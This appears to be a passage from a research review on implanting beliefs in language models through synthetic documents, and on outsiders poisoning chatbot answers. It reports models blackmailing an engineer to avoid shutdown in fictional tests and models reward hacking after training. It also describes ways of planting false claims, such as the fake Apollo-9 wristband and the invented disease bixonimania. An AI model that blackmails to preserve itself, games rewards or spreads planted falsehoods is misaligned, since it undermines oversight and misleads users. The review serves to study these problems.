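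A low score could also mean that a model has become indifferent, which isn't a fault. The researchers therefore estimated how often three items would form a circle, with the model preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. For items that Qwen ranked close together, the estimated rate rose from 12% to 18%, compared with the 25% that random choices would give.

Training can harm a model's preferences and its sense of reality to different degrees. The five false facts caused fairly little drift but reduced Qwen's decisiveness to 0.31, lower than the AuditBench documents did. They also reduced its average score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and tool use from 79 to 64, but only to 78 with grafting. With the AuditBench documents, grafting protected these abilities only slightly in Qwen and not at all in Llama.

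The worst damage occurred in the mid-training experiment, where the researchers trained all the weights instead of an adapter. After SDF, the finished model solved 3% of grade-school math problems, down from 82%. The grafted model solved 65%.

Other researchers have reported similar side effects. Nutter and colleagues cite McDougall, Conmy and Nanda as reporting damage to capabilities and preferences, and Sutradhar and Roger cite Højmark and Scheurer as reporting damage unrelated to the implanted fact. In *Your model organisms might be fried* (2026), Tan, Bostock and colleagues tested a range of "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately give a flaw to study it. Most had less consistent preferences than the models they came from. Many did well on a standard knowledge test but followed instructions less reliably and predicted ordinary web text less well, so a developer who ran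 only the knowledge test would have missed the damage.

Tan and colleagues also counted how often the Qwen models trained on AuditBench documents mentioned Nexus or PRISM-4 when their system prompt didn't. The names appeared in 15% of more than 18,000 completions. In a sample of the completions containing these names, 41% were unrelated to AI or technology, equivalent to about 6% of all completions. About half of the unrelated ones also described the hidden habit as if it were a documented fact.

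Such side effects make experiments hard to interpret. If a model trained to lie about one subject also says false things about others, the lying may have spread, or the model may have become worse at telling what is real.

One commenter, replying to Tan and colleagues, doubted that the models are badly damaged. The commenter accepted that the loss of consistent preferences might be meaningful but called the rest of the evidence weak, and argued that the models are still good assistants whose habits are too obvious to make a good test of detection methods. Another fault was that one Qwen model used its reasoning format correctly only 56% of the time. One of the AuditBench developers said the team had trained the Qwen models in a chat format without any reasoning, which would probably have caused this whatever the documents said.

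## Documents that say they are false, and telling the model

Labeling fake documents as fake might keep them from changing what a model believes. Slocum and colleagues tested this with the claims from their earlier experiments. The labels protected the model mainly from claims that contradicted much of what it already knew.

### Warnings in the training documents

In the simplest version, every document opened with a sentence calling it a "synthetic document inserted into LLM training data" to make models believe something false. A longer version also summarized the false description of the world and identified which parts were untrue. With this version, a document on baking would open with a statement that 450°F is wrong and then recommend that temperature.

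Both warnings reduced belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on more plausible ones, such as the false result of the Kansas abortion vote. But when the researchers asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily found the warning and identified the documents as false.

Even a more conspicuous label, "this is a fake document from Makebelievistan", did not reduce belief in the plausible claims. The researchers also put a warning into invented conversations that taught the false claims, to test whether a model is more critical of conversations than of documents. The warning worked slightly better at the start of the user's message than at the start of the assistant's reply, but again only for egregious claims.

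Instructing the model to pretend did prevent belief. In this version, each training conversation began with a system prompt that introduced "a FALSE set of facts", gave the false description and told the model to pretend to the user that it was true. When the researchers removed the prompt after training and asked their usual questions, the model showed no belief in any class of claim.

| What the model read first | Training format | Egregious claims | More plausible claims |
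|---|---|---|---|
| Warning that the text is false | Documents | Weaker belief | Little or no change |
| Warning that the text is false | Conversations | Weaker belief | No change |
| Instruction to pretend | Documents | No belief | Some belief remains |
| Instruction to pretend | Conversations | No belief | No belief |

The conversation format and the instruction to pretend fully protected the model only when used together. The format alone didn't protect it, and the instruction placed above a document protected it only partially. Anthropic calls a similar effect inoculation prompting. If the training prompts ask for a bad behavior, the model is less likely to show it later when nobody asks for it.

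### Reading a label and learning from it

Slocum and colleagues offer two possible explanations for why the warnings failed. A model may be able to recognize a false document when asked but not use this ability during training, or it may recognize the document as false and learn the claim anyway.

Their experiments don't decide between the two readings. There is some evidence that models leave this kind of ability unused even without any training. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that models objected less to false statements in a user's message when the user wanted information than when the user asked them to verify the statement. A more direct test would be to examine a model's activations while it reads a labeled training document. If they showed clear signs of doubt and the belief formed anyway, the second reading would be right.

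Under either reading, the training loss does little to make the model use the label. When a model answers a question about a labeled document, both the label and the claim are in its context. In training, it only has to predict the text after the label. That text recommends 450°F, so making "450" more likely reduces the loss. When a user later asks for a baking temperature, there is no label in the conversation. To avoid repeating the false figure, the model would need to have stored the fact that it came from labeled documents, and to recall that fact along with the figure. Next-token prediction doesn't reward the model for doing either. The document tag also doesn't confine a belief to tagged text.

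An ordinary model usually keeps track of where a claim in its prompt came from, but training can weaken this too. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* includes two answers from a model trained to adopt claims in its prompt. In them, the model presented a false claim as established knowledge, invented authorities to support it and dismissed the true account as outdated.

Slocum and colleagues suggest that pretense works because training then changes the part of the model that handles role-play and leaves its ordinary, truthful behavior alone. They didn't test this directly, and a simpler effect may contribute. For a token to which the model gives probability $p$, the training step raises that token's score in proportion to

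$$1 - p$$

If the model gives "450" a probability of 0.01, the factor is 0.99. If an instruction to pretend has raised the probability to 0.9, the factor is only 0.1, so the same sentence teaches the model about a tenth as much. This can't be the whole explanation. The longer warning also revealed the claim in advance, which should have made the rest of the document easier to predict, but it didn't protect the model from plausible claims.

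Training on the documents also changes how realistic a model rates them. Trained models rated the documents on their own topic as more realistic than the original Llama model did. For some plausible claims, including the Kansas vote, they rated the documents as more realistic than ordinary web pages. A developer who wants a model to screen out fake records should therefore have it do so before it is trained on them.

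### Learning which sources to trust

A label might work better if the model had first learned what the label implies about whether a text is true. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested whether ordinary finetuning can teach this. They gave famous people meaningless aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra, and finetuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model in two stages.

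1. The model trained on definitions, which link an alias to a person, and on separate questions and answers about the aliases. Each definition began with one of two random strings. After one string, the definition always agreed with the answers. If it said that xyz was Cleopatra, the answer to what xyz did was "queen". After the other string, the definition was always wrong.
2. The model trained on definitions of new aliases, again with both strings, but without any questions. All these definitions were correct, so only the string in front could suggest which ones to trust.

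When the model then answered questions about the new aliases, it did better on those whose definitions had followed the reliable string. The difference was small but consistent over 20 repetitions with different aliases and strings. The loss on the two kinds of definition was essentially the same, so the model had learned to predict both equally well, and the only difference was in how much it used them to answer questions.

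A source's record could also outweigh the accuracy of a particular definition. In another experiment, the strings were no longer perfectly consistent: one came with correct definitions 95% of the time, and the other with wrong definitions 95% of the time. The model relied more on the wrong definitions from the mostly reliable source than on the correct ones from the mostly unreliable source.

When the researchers asked directly who an alias stood for, the model did best on definitions with a third string it had never seen before, better even than on those with the reliable string. This doesn't fit a simple explanation based on trust, and the researchers couldn't account for it. When the model trained on everything in a single stage, it did better on definitions with the reliable string.

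They propose that the first stage changes how learning a definition affects the answers to related questions. A small training step on a definition $d$ changes the loss on a question $q$ by approximately

$$\Delta L_q \approx -\eta\, \nabla L_q \cdot \nabla L_d$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and each gradient $\nabla L$ is the direction in which the weights would have to move to increase that loss fastest. If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning the definition also teaches the answer. If they are at right angles, the model can memorize the definition without using it. After the first stage, the gradients were more closely aligned for definitions with the reliable string, even for aliases on which the model had not yet trained. Why ordinary training produces this alignment is still unclear.

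The string seems to have had its effect during training, rather than through the model recalling the source when it answered. In the standard setup, linear probes on the model's activations during a question could not identify which string had come before the alias's definition. A warning label would also have to take effect during training.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also replaced the random strings with "is" and "is not" and skipped the first stage. The model was then better at naming the person behind an alias when the definition had used "is". But "is" had no advantage on questions about that person's attributes, such as the country where they lived. A plain denial affected the direct answer but did not stop the association from carrying over to other questions, much as a warning above a document does not stop a model from learning a plausible claim.

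### A preference for formal text

Models also acquire preferences in pretraining. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) wrote two conflicting sets of facts about each of 1,000 invented people, including different birth dates and employers. Five texts in one style supported the first set, and five in another style supported the second. They finetuned Llama 2 7B on all the texts, then compared the probabilities it gave to the two versions of each fact. A model with no preference would give each style's version the higher probability 50% of the time.

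| Styles compared | How often the first style won |
|---|---|
| Newspaper and novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report and novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper and social media | 60.7% |
| Correct and poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Newspaper and scientific report | 50.3% |

The preference varied a lot between kinds of fact. The model favored the newspaper version over the novel version for 80% of birth dates but only 55% of employers. It still favored newspapers 65% of the time when the test sentences read like a novel, so matching styles does not fully explain the preference.

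The model also learned faster from newspaper text when there was no conflict, so the preference may arise partly because such text states facts in a form that is easier to learn. But Li and colleagues changed the preference by adding neutrally written biographies of some of the people. When these agreed equally often with the newspaper and the novel, the preference disappeared, even for people without added biographies. When nine out of ten agreed with the novel, the model came to prefer novels.

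They conclude that a model learns which features of a text tend to accompany agreement with the rest of the training data. These features can be fairly abstract. In one test, all texts cited the same invented newspaper, and the model learned to prefer claims from issues numbered below 1,000 or from later ones, depending on which the other biographies supported.

This suggests another reason why the warnings failed. Slocum and colleagues put them on thousands of documents that agreed with one another, so within the finetuning data a warning indicated that a document agreed with the others. The labeled text conflicted with a large body of earlier knowledge only when the claims were egregious, and the warnings had some effect only on those claims. Training a model first on labeled documents that other documents contradict would test this explanation.

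### Why famous names made little difference

Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents in four ways to test whether a document's source affects how well it implants a belief. One version used only well-known, credible people and institutions, another used fictional but believable ones, and a third removed every affiliation and sign of credibility. These three versions implanted beliefs about equally well. The fourth replaced technical language with everyday words, and belief fell somewhat on certain tests.

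The setups differ in ways that could explain the weak effect. Li and colleagues gave the model two conflicting sources for each fact, so even a slight preference for one could decide the outcome. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents that all supported the same claim, and belief in the more plausible claims was already high with 10,000. If a less credible source halved the effect of each document, 40,000 documents would have the effect of 20,000, and most of the tests would barely show the difference.

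The signals of credibility also differed. In the experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, the string perfectly predicted accuracy and was the only clue available. A university's name is a much weaker guide, because both accurate and inaccurate texts mention universities. Replacing one name with another also leaves the formal style intact. Only the rewrite that changed the style weakened belief, as expected if the model prefers formal text. However, that rewrite also made the documents more generic, and the side-by-side test where belief fell most uses highly technical descriptions.

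Model size is an unlikely explanation. Among the smaller models, both the trust in reliable strings and the preference for newspapers grew with size, and Slocum and colleagues used a much larger model.

Sources have a clearer effect on claims in a prompt, where the model has the attribution in its context when it responds. *Pushback in a Haystack* reports that, in several languages, models object less to a false statement attributed to a textbook than to one attributed to a friend.

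### The dispute over disclosure

A developer can also tell the model about the training instead of labeling each document. After Wang and colleagues published their method, researchers disagreed about whether this would be enough. Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, called the method a bad idea, arguing that it sets developers and models against each other, will make models more distrustful, and produces brittle beliefs. Sam Marks, one of the method's developers at Anthropic, defended it.

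Kulveit mainly argues that false information in finetuning data differs from the lies in web text and users' messages, which are inevitable and which a model has to cope with. Developers select finetuning data to guide the model, so it is one of the few sources the model could have reason to trust. He thinks disclosure doesn't solve this problem, because the model then learns that its developers use even this source to deceive it. It might then start to doubt everything it learns from finetuning.

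Marks thinks the danger lies mainly in widely used models, and that telling such a model about the technique would remove most of the danger, even without revealing which facts are false. He compares this to a virology professor who announces on the first day that the course includes some false information to hinder anyone who wants to build a weapon. Students would probably still trust the professor on other matters. Marks sees less need to tell research models, because fewer copies of them exist and developers less often need them to believe a promise.

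Kulveit doubts that developers can keep the two groups apart. Safety experiments are most informative when the model can't tell them from real use. If only deployed models receive honest disclosures, a model can use them to tell which situation it is in. If the model can't tell, its distrust of experiments may carry over to real use. Marks concedes much of this and adds that laboratories already tell models many false things in tests.

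To support his prediction of distrust, Kulveit would need to compare models trained on false documents with models trained on equally many true ones, and fully disclose the training to both groups. If he is right, the models trained on false documents should be slower to accept accurate information from the developer on unrelated subjects. Nutter and colleagues found that, as a side effect, their models instead became more willing to call invented things real, but that test didn't measure trust in a developer.

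Marks would need to show that any distrust stays limited to the disclosed subject. He asked Kulveit whether a model that knows about false virology textbooks, and knows that everything else is honest, would trust people less on other topics. There is already some evidence that disclosure wouldn't defeat the purpose of the training. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of the article announcing the method, with references to the claims they were testing removed, and then implanted those claims. In a second test, they put the article in the prompt of models that already held the beliefs. Neither the training on paraphrases nor the article in the prompt reduced the models' belief in the claims.

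This result also weakens the comparison with the virology course, where a student who hears the professor's warning can check a fact before relying on it. The models had a description of the method and still gave the false answers, so disclosing the method may be honest without helping a model avoid those answers.

On brittleness, Kulveit compares the models to Soviet party members who could repeat the official news on the right occasions without necessarily believing it. He expects that a model able to reflect on its beliefs would discover many of the false ones. Marks answers that the training uses documents rather than teaching the assistant to recite anything, and that the assistant later gives the false answers in conversation, even when asked for what is actually true. Both regard the question as empirical. Models gave up egregious claims under scrutiny, which favors Kulveit, but kept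 plausible ones, which favors Marks. However, the longest reasoning Slocum and colleagues tested was only 1,200 tokens. Kulveit's case would be much stronger if a more capable model, thinking for longer and without looking anything up, gave up plausible implanted claims while keeping true ones it had learned in the same way.

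## Documents that describe the model itself

Training a model on a document about its own behavior can make the document true, whereas the cake documents stay false however many models train on them. If an article reports that Anthropic's model Claude never cheats, and Claude trains on that article, Claude may cheat less often.

For *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic had a model write two sets of documents about reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in grading. One set described a fictional world where Claude follows the user's intent and never hacks, and the other described a world where Claude cares most about its reward and hacks whenever it can. The documents discussed hacking without showing any examples of it. Both sets used words about rewards and machine learning about equally often, so a difference between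 models trained on the two sets should come from what the documents claimed.

The researchers further trained pretrained models on one of two sets of documents, either about a Claude that hacks or about a Claude that doesn't, then gave them tasks that invited a shortcut. In one task, the models wrote a persuasive review of a phone, and an answer counted as a hack if it exaggerated the phone's features or played down reported problems. The largest model in one series hacked in 4.7% of its answers before this training, 9.1% after the documents about a Claude that hacks, and 3.5% after those about a Claude that doesn't. For the pretrained version of Claude Haiku, a smaller model, the corresponding rates were 4.1%, 7.2% and 2.9%. Two other models responded to only one of the two sets.

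The training moved behavior in the direction the documents described, but not very far. A model that behaved exactly as described would have hacked almost always or never. The training also made the models reason more about the topic. The share of answers in which the largest model reasoned about maximizing its reward rose from 0.5% to 7.3% after the documents about hacking, and to 2.2% after the documents about not hacking. Hu and colleagues think the second increase occurred because some of the documents about not hacking described following the user's intent as the best way to maximize reward.

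### From description to behavior

When a model acts on a fact from its training documents that the prompt doesn't mention, researchers call it out-of-context reasoning. To act on documents about Claude, the model has to learn what Claude does, treat the answer it is writing as Claude's, and produce what Claude would produce, but it doesn't need to write out these steps. In some of the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the documents changed how often a model told users what they wanted to hear about politics when it had to answer without reasoning first.

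A simplified formula shows what this depends on. Suppose the model could be writing for any of several characters $c$, such as Claude, a generic AI assistant or a robot from a film. Then

$$P(\text{action} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_c P(c \mid \text{prompt})\; P(\text{action} \mid c)$$

Documents about Claude change the second factor only for Claude. Suppose they lower Claude's rate of cheating from 10% to zero, but on a certain prompt the model writes as Claude only 60% of the time. The other 40% of the time, it writes as an AI whose rate of cheating is 30%. The model's overall rate of cheating on that prompt then falls from 18% to 12%, even though it has fully learned that Claude doesn't cheat.

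Nobody has measured these quantities, but several results are consistent with this account. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4, placed in a fictional scenario where it could sabotage research, misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Models trained on documents about Claude's values also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think", which the paper interprets as a sign that the model doesn't fully identify with Claude. The difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, a finished product.

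*Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) compared two sets of documents that both favored animal welfare. One set claimed that AI assistants come to empathize with other species on their own as they learn to be helpful, honest and harmless. The other described the benefits of considering animal welfare and didn't mention AI. The documents about AI systems made the model's answers noticeably more compassionate.

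### What models learn from text about other AIs

Ordinary pretraining text already describes many AIs, including the murderous computers of science fiction and the deceptive systems in research papers. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text makes a model behave worse. They trained four models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens each, changing only the text about AI. One model trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, they added synthetic documents about AIs in high-stakes situations to the ordinary text, amounting to about 1% of the total. The AIs made the harmful choice in one model's documents and the responsible choice in the other's.

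The test asked each model to choose between two actions in 4,174 situations. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents. The table gives the share of harmful choices before any post-training:

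| Text about AI in the training data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about harmful AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about responsible AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The model had trained on an average of about 2,800 documents for each question behind the drop from 45 to 9%, so the drop from 40 to 6% is better evidence that it learned something general about how AIs behave. The documents about harmful AIs had no such wider effect, possibly because ordinary text already describes so many harmful AIs that a few more make little difference.

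Adding documents about responsible AIs worked much better than removing text about AI. Tice and colleagues point out that a model trained on the filtered text has hardly seen an AI in a high-stakes situation, while the added documents often describe an AI that considers the harmful option and rejects it. The documents also worked when added late. After post-training, a model that had read them throughout pretraining chose the harmful option 13.2% of the time, and one that had read a tenth as many at the end chose it 15.2% of the time. Adding the documents lowered scores on tests of ability by two to four points.

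These questions measure what a model predicts an AI assistant would choose, which may differ from what the model itself would do in a long task. Models of this size are too weak for a more realistic test, and the researchers had the budget for only one training run per version.

### Teaching values to Claude

Anthropic uses this kind of training in its products. In 2025, the company reported that models from several developers sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the cause was a gap in its safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations without tool use. When the model worked alone with access to a company's email, it fell back on what pretraining had taught it about how AIs behave in dramatic stories.

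The researchers tried to change that expectation by further training pretrained models on generated documents that discussed Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out the character and values it wants Claude to have, and on openly fictional stories about AIs that live up to it. Many of the stories described how an AI set boundaries or dealt with criticism of itself in ordinary difficult conversations. The stories weren't designed to target blackmail or the other situations in the tests. The researchers then finetuned each model on a small set of general conversations so that it could work as an assistant. With a large collection of these documents, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

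The researchers also rewrote documents about Claude as conversations in which a user asks about its values and the assistant answers. Models trained on the original documents recalled facts about the constitution better and made up less about it than models trained on the conversations. The gap was smaller on open-ended questions about values. One explanation they offer is that a model learns most of its facts from documents, whereas a conversation full of unfamiliar claims might also teach it that the assistant makes things up.

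Other experiments suggest that training examples work better when they include reasons. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs, averaged over three scenarios. Training on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also discussed its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on conversations in which the assistant advises a *user* about an ethical dilemma worked just as well and took far less data. The benefit of including reasons may explain why stories that narrate a character's thoughts are useful.

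A shorter account, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this test. That result can't all be credited to the documents, because Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios resembling the test, and Anthropic also improved its training conversations and reinforcement learning in the same period. The drop from 65% to 19% is better evidence of the documents' effect, because the comparison model differed only in not being trained on them.

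*Alignment pretraining could backfire* argues that a capable model could easily recognize such documents as fabricated, since nothing else in its training data refers to them, and might come to mistrust its developers deeply. A reply suggests telling the model that the stories are synthetic and predicts that they would work equally well. The results on document labels give this some support, because models learned plausible claims even from documents with a warning. A story about a decent AI also doesn't have to deceive the model, just as a novel can teach a reader how a decent person behaves without claiming that the person exists. This gives Anthropic's stories an advantage over the cake documents and over documents that report invented facts about Claude as news.

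### How long the effects last

Models are usually trained on these documents before post-training, which may undo the documents' effects. Hu and colleagues put their models through several kinds of post-training similar to Anthropic's own. The worst effects of the documents about hacking, such as attempts to overwrite the code that graded a program, completely or almost completely disappeared. Milder effects, such as telling users what they wanted to hear, sometimes remained. More of the effects survived reinforcement learning than finetuning on example conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that this is because finetuning trains the model on answers from outside, while reinforcement learning uses answers the model produced itself.

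Brazilek and Tidmarsh found something similar with Llama 3.1 8B. After training on about 3,000 documents, the model scored 77% on a test of compassion toward animals, compared with 40% after training on a similar number of conversations. Part of this difference may be because the documents contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens. They then finetuned both versions on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals. After 2,500 examples, the version trained on documents scored 48% and the one trained on conversations scored 42%. After 5,000, both scored about 52%. In another experiment, this kind of finetuning greatly reduced compassion, but reinforcement learning for general helpfulness did not.

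The clearest evidence of fading comes from models with 120 billion weights that Cho, Tice and colleagues (2026) released with *Constitutional Midtraining*. They trained one model on an equal mixture of value documents and ordinary text, and a control model on ordinary text alone. Both then went through the same instruction training and reinforcement learning. Before this later training, Cho and colleagues measured how often the models chose blackmail. Nutter and colleagues tested the later versions:

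| Stage | With value documents | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Before instruction training | 0% | 19% |
| After instruction training | 31.5% | 37% |
| After reinforcement learning | 32.5% | 45% |

Each of the later figures comes from 400 runs. The gap of 5.5 points after instruction training is about 1.6 standard errors, so it could be chance. The final gap of 12.5 points is 3.7 standard errors, so the documents probably still had some effect. But by then the model trained on them chose blackmail in about a third of runs. Later training had made blackmail more common in both models, so it did more than erase what the model had learned from the documents.

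The order of training seems to have caused much of this loss. When Nutter and colleagues instead added the weight change from the value documents to the later versions of the control model, the blackmail rate was 1.2% after instruction training and 0.2% after reinforcement learning. The documents could therefore still affect the finished model when no further training followed, but a developer who adds them earlier can't expect the same result.

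OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports mostly negative results from a more realistic training process. Korbak and colleagues started with a pretrained model the size of OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. They trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about responsible AIs that Tice and colleagues had published, trained a second on documents about harmful AIs, and left a third out of this step. They then trained all three to reason about mathematics, code and similar subjects, without any safety training.

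On Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, the models ranked as expected, although the differences were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the model trained on documents about responsible AIs and the one trained on documents about harmful AIs behaved about equally well on all but two of the tests, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. When the models acted as agents, their behavior did not differ significantly on average.

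OpenAI suggests that training on documents about alignment may help mainly by making the subject more salient to the model, whether the AIs described behave well or badly. This would also explain an odd result from Tice and colleagues. Their model trained on documents about harmful AIs made more harmful choices than the one trained on ordinary text before post-training, but fewer afterwards. However, the model trained on documents about responsible AIs was still the best of the four. With a prompt asking it to be helpful, harmless and honest, it chose harmful actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

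Anthropic reports better persistence. In experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, models trained on documents about the constitution kept their advantage throughout reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behavior and so reinforced what the documents had taught. The post-training by Tice and colleagues also included many safety examples, while OpenAI deliberately used none and the instructions used by Brazilek and Tidmarsh had nothing to do with animals. The effects of documents may therefore last mainly when later training supports them. However, the studies used different models, documents and tests, and none varied the later training enough to settle this.

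### Changing what later training teaches

Documents can also affect what a model learns next, even if they hardly change how it behaves now. Hu and colleagues saw signs of this in a model that was trained on documents about a Claude that hacks and then finetuned to be helpful. The model rarely reasoned about reward. When they later trained it on tasks that rewarded hacking, it began to reason about reward much more often than models that had not been trained on those documents, although all the models learned to hack.

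Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) used this effect deliberately in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained models on documents that linked unrelated traits, such as a preference for certain cheeses and pro-American values. Models then trained to have one of the traits also tended to develop the other. McDougall, Conmy and Nanda (2026) followed up this work using Google's Gemini 3 Flash in *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*. They found that the conversations used after the documents were themselves effective at instilling traits that persisted in unfamiliar situations.

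Jose and Stastny wanted documents to break a link between traits instead, so that a model that learned to reward hack would not become misaligned in other ways. One way to think about this link is that the model learns what kind of character it is from what training rewards it for doing. In that case, the odds that the character is bad change as follows:

$$\frac{P(\text{bad} \mid \text{hacks})}{P(\text{good} \mid \text{hacks})} = \frac{P(\text{bad})}{P(\text{good})} \times \frac{P(\text{hacks} \mid \text{bad})}{P(\text{hacks} \mid \text{good})}$$

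Suppose the probability of a bad character starts at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, and the model has learned from pretraining that bad AIs are nine times as likely to hack as good ones. Learning to hack then raises the probability to 32%. If the model instead believed that good AIs hack just as often, hacking would not be evidence of a bad character, and the probability would stay at 5%. A prompt that describes hacking as acceptable has roughly this effect, because it gives a good assistant a reason to hack.

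The 56,000 documents were meant to give the model this belief permanently. One was an invented magazine article, dated 2035, about how the AI industry had come to value systems that find loopholes in their instructions. The trained model passed the belief-depth tests and judged its own hacked answers more favorably than the original model did.

But once both models had learned to hack, the one with the documents was more misaligned, and the two models' scores didn't overlap in repeated runs. It did worse on each of the ten measures averaged into the overall score. It also learned to hack sooner, but this probably doesn't explain the difference, because all these models were hacking almost every time by the end.

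Part of the gap existed before the models learned to hack. On one of the ten measures, a blackmail scenario, the documents alone raised the score from about 0 to about 0.9, which adds roughly 0.09 to the average. Jose and Stastny don't know why, although critics have called scenarios of this type unrealistic. Without this measure, the pattern remains:

| | Before reinforcement learning | After learning to hack |
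|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.265 | 0.298 |
| Model trained on the documents | 0.298 | 0.432 |

Learning to hack raised the score by 0.134 in the model trained on the documents, but by only 0.033 in the original model. After training on a version of the problems without the flaws, the model trained on the documents scored only 0.334, so most of its increase came from hacking rather than from further training.

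Prompts that called hacking acceptable gave protection that the documents did not. They worked even on the model trained on the documents, although one wording was unreliable. If that model had fully absorbed what the documents said, it should not have needed the prompt.

### New associations and old ones

Jose and Stastny's explanation is that documents can create a new association much more easily than they can override an old one. They tested whether documents could create one by using 19,000 that claimed models that hack also tend to judge actions by their consequences. The original model had no such association. Learning to hack alone hardly changed how it answered moral questions, and neither did training on the documents alone. But when a model was trained on the documents and then learned to hack, it justified its moral choices by their consequences substantially more often.

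The association between hacking and bad behavior existed before the model was trained on documents that called hacking acceptable. Those documents contained about 200 million tokens, compared with the hundreds of billions or trillions in pretraining. They changed the model's statements about hacking but apparently not the association that later training relied on. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents even strengthened this association, which in the formula would mean that hacking became stronger evidence of a bad character.

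The belief-depth tests can't detect this, because they measure a model as it is now. To find out, researchers would have to train the model further on something where the belief should make a difference.

The distinction between new and old associations fits the results, but the experiments don't establish it. The documents about acceptable hacking were also meant to create a new association, between hacking and being helpful. Success meant making a trait appear in one experiment and preventing one in the other, and prevention may be harder. The documents and the prompt also didn't say quite the same thing. The prompt told the model that hacking was fine on the task in front of it, while the magazine article praised AIs that find loopholes *and tell people about them*, which a model that quietly exploits a faulty test doesn't do. Jose and Stastny think that documents about the specific hacks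 might have worked better.

All of these results come from one set of programming problems and one model, which was trained with an adapter instead of on all its weights. Companies may use far more text when they train a model on its intended values, and that might be enough to override an old association. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their documents would make a model less likely to learn reward hacking from training that encourages it.

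## False facts planted by outsiders

Outsiders can't choose a model's training data, but they can publish false claims where a model may pick them up. A developer may collect the text and train a model on it, which puts the claims into the weights. A chatbot may also find the page through a web search while answering a question and repeat the claims.

Retrieving a false claim from the web doesn't change the model's weights, so the claim disappears from the answers when the page goes offline or better pages outrank it. An ordinary model also usually names its source, as *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* found for claims in a prompt. Readers can check that source, but a claim learned in training comes without one.

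Retrieval is also much faster than training. A search engine can find a new page within hours, while collecting text and then training and testing a model takes months. The time between publication and the first false answer is therefore a good clue to whether the claim came from retrieval or training.

### The fake wristband

On March 15, 2026, the state broadcaster China Central Television (CCTV) showed how easily a chatbot can end up recommending a product that doesn't exist. According to China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026), an industry insider had invented a smart wristband called Apollo-9 in a single afternoon. Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) reports that he used software to publish more than ten fake articles about it, and that two AI models ranked it highly within days. One chatbot told users about the wristband's "quantum-entanglement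 sensors", according to The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026). The broadcast didn't name the chatbots.

The evidence suggests that the false recommendations came from retrieval rather than training. GMT8 Press' *In‑Depth Analysis Of The “GEO Chaos” Exposed On 315* reports that answers changed within two hours, and no developer trains and releases a new model that quickly. Cheng (2026), in *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*, also describes the marketing technique as an attempt to manipulate what AI retrieves when it answers. However, OECD's *AI Data Poisoning via GEO Manipulates Recommendations and Misleads Consumers in China* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes the recommendations to poisoned training data.

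The blogger aritang reports that AI models now correctly identify Apollo-9 as the fake product from the broadcast, because news coverage has become the main source on it. The models have not become better at recognizing fakes. The day after the broadcast, someone successfully repeated the trick with another invented product.

A hoax from the previous month has also been mistaken for training-data poisoning. A journalist published an article on his own website that ranked him first among technology reporters at eating hot dogs. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini repeated this as fact within about 24 hours, according to *Poisoning AI Training Data*, a post on the security expert Schneier's blog. Despite the title, the timing again suggests a web search.

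### The invented disease

It is less clear how language models picked up bixonimania, a fake eyelid condition that Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg invented and attributed to blue light from screens. In early 2024, her team uploaded two fake studies to a preprint server, where researchers post papers before review, and she also mentioned the condition in blogs. She explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that she wanted to show students how text gets into models through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training.

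ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all presented bixonimania, a fabricated disease, as real, according to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026). But when Osmanovic Thunström described red eyelids, a chatbot would first suggest conjunctivitis, allergies and other conditions. It would suggest bixonimania only after she had ruled these out and mentioned screens.

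The studies contained obvious clues, including a statement in the methods section that the entire paper was made up and an acknowledgement of colleagues on the Starship *Enterprise*. Models can learn plausible claims from training documents that carry a warning, but a chatbot that finds a paper through a search can also overlook such clues. The clues therefore don't reveal whether a chatbot picked up the false claims in training or through a search.

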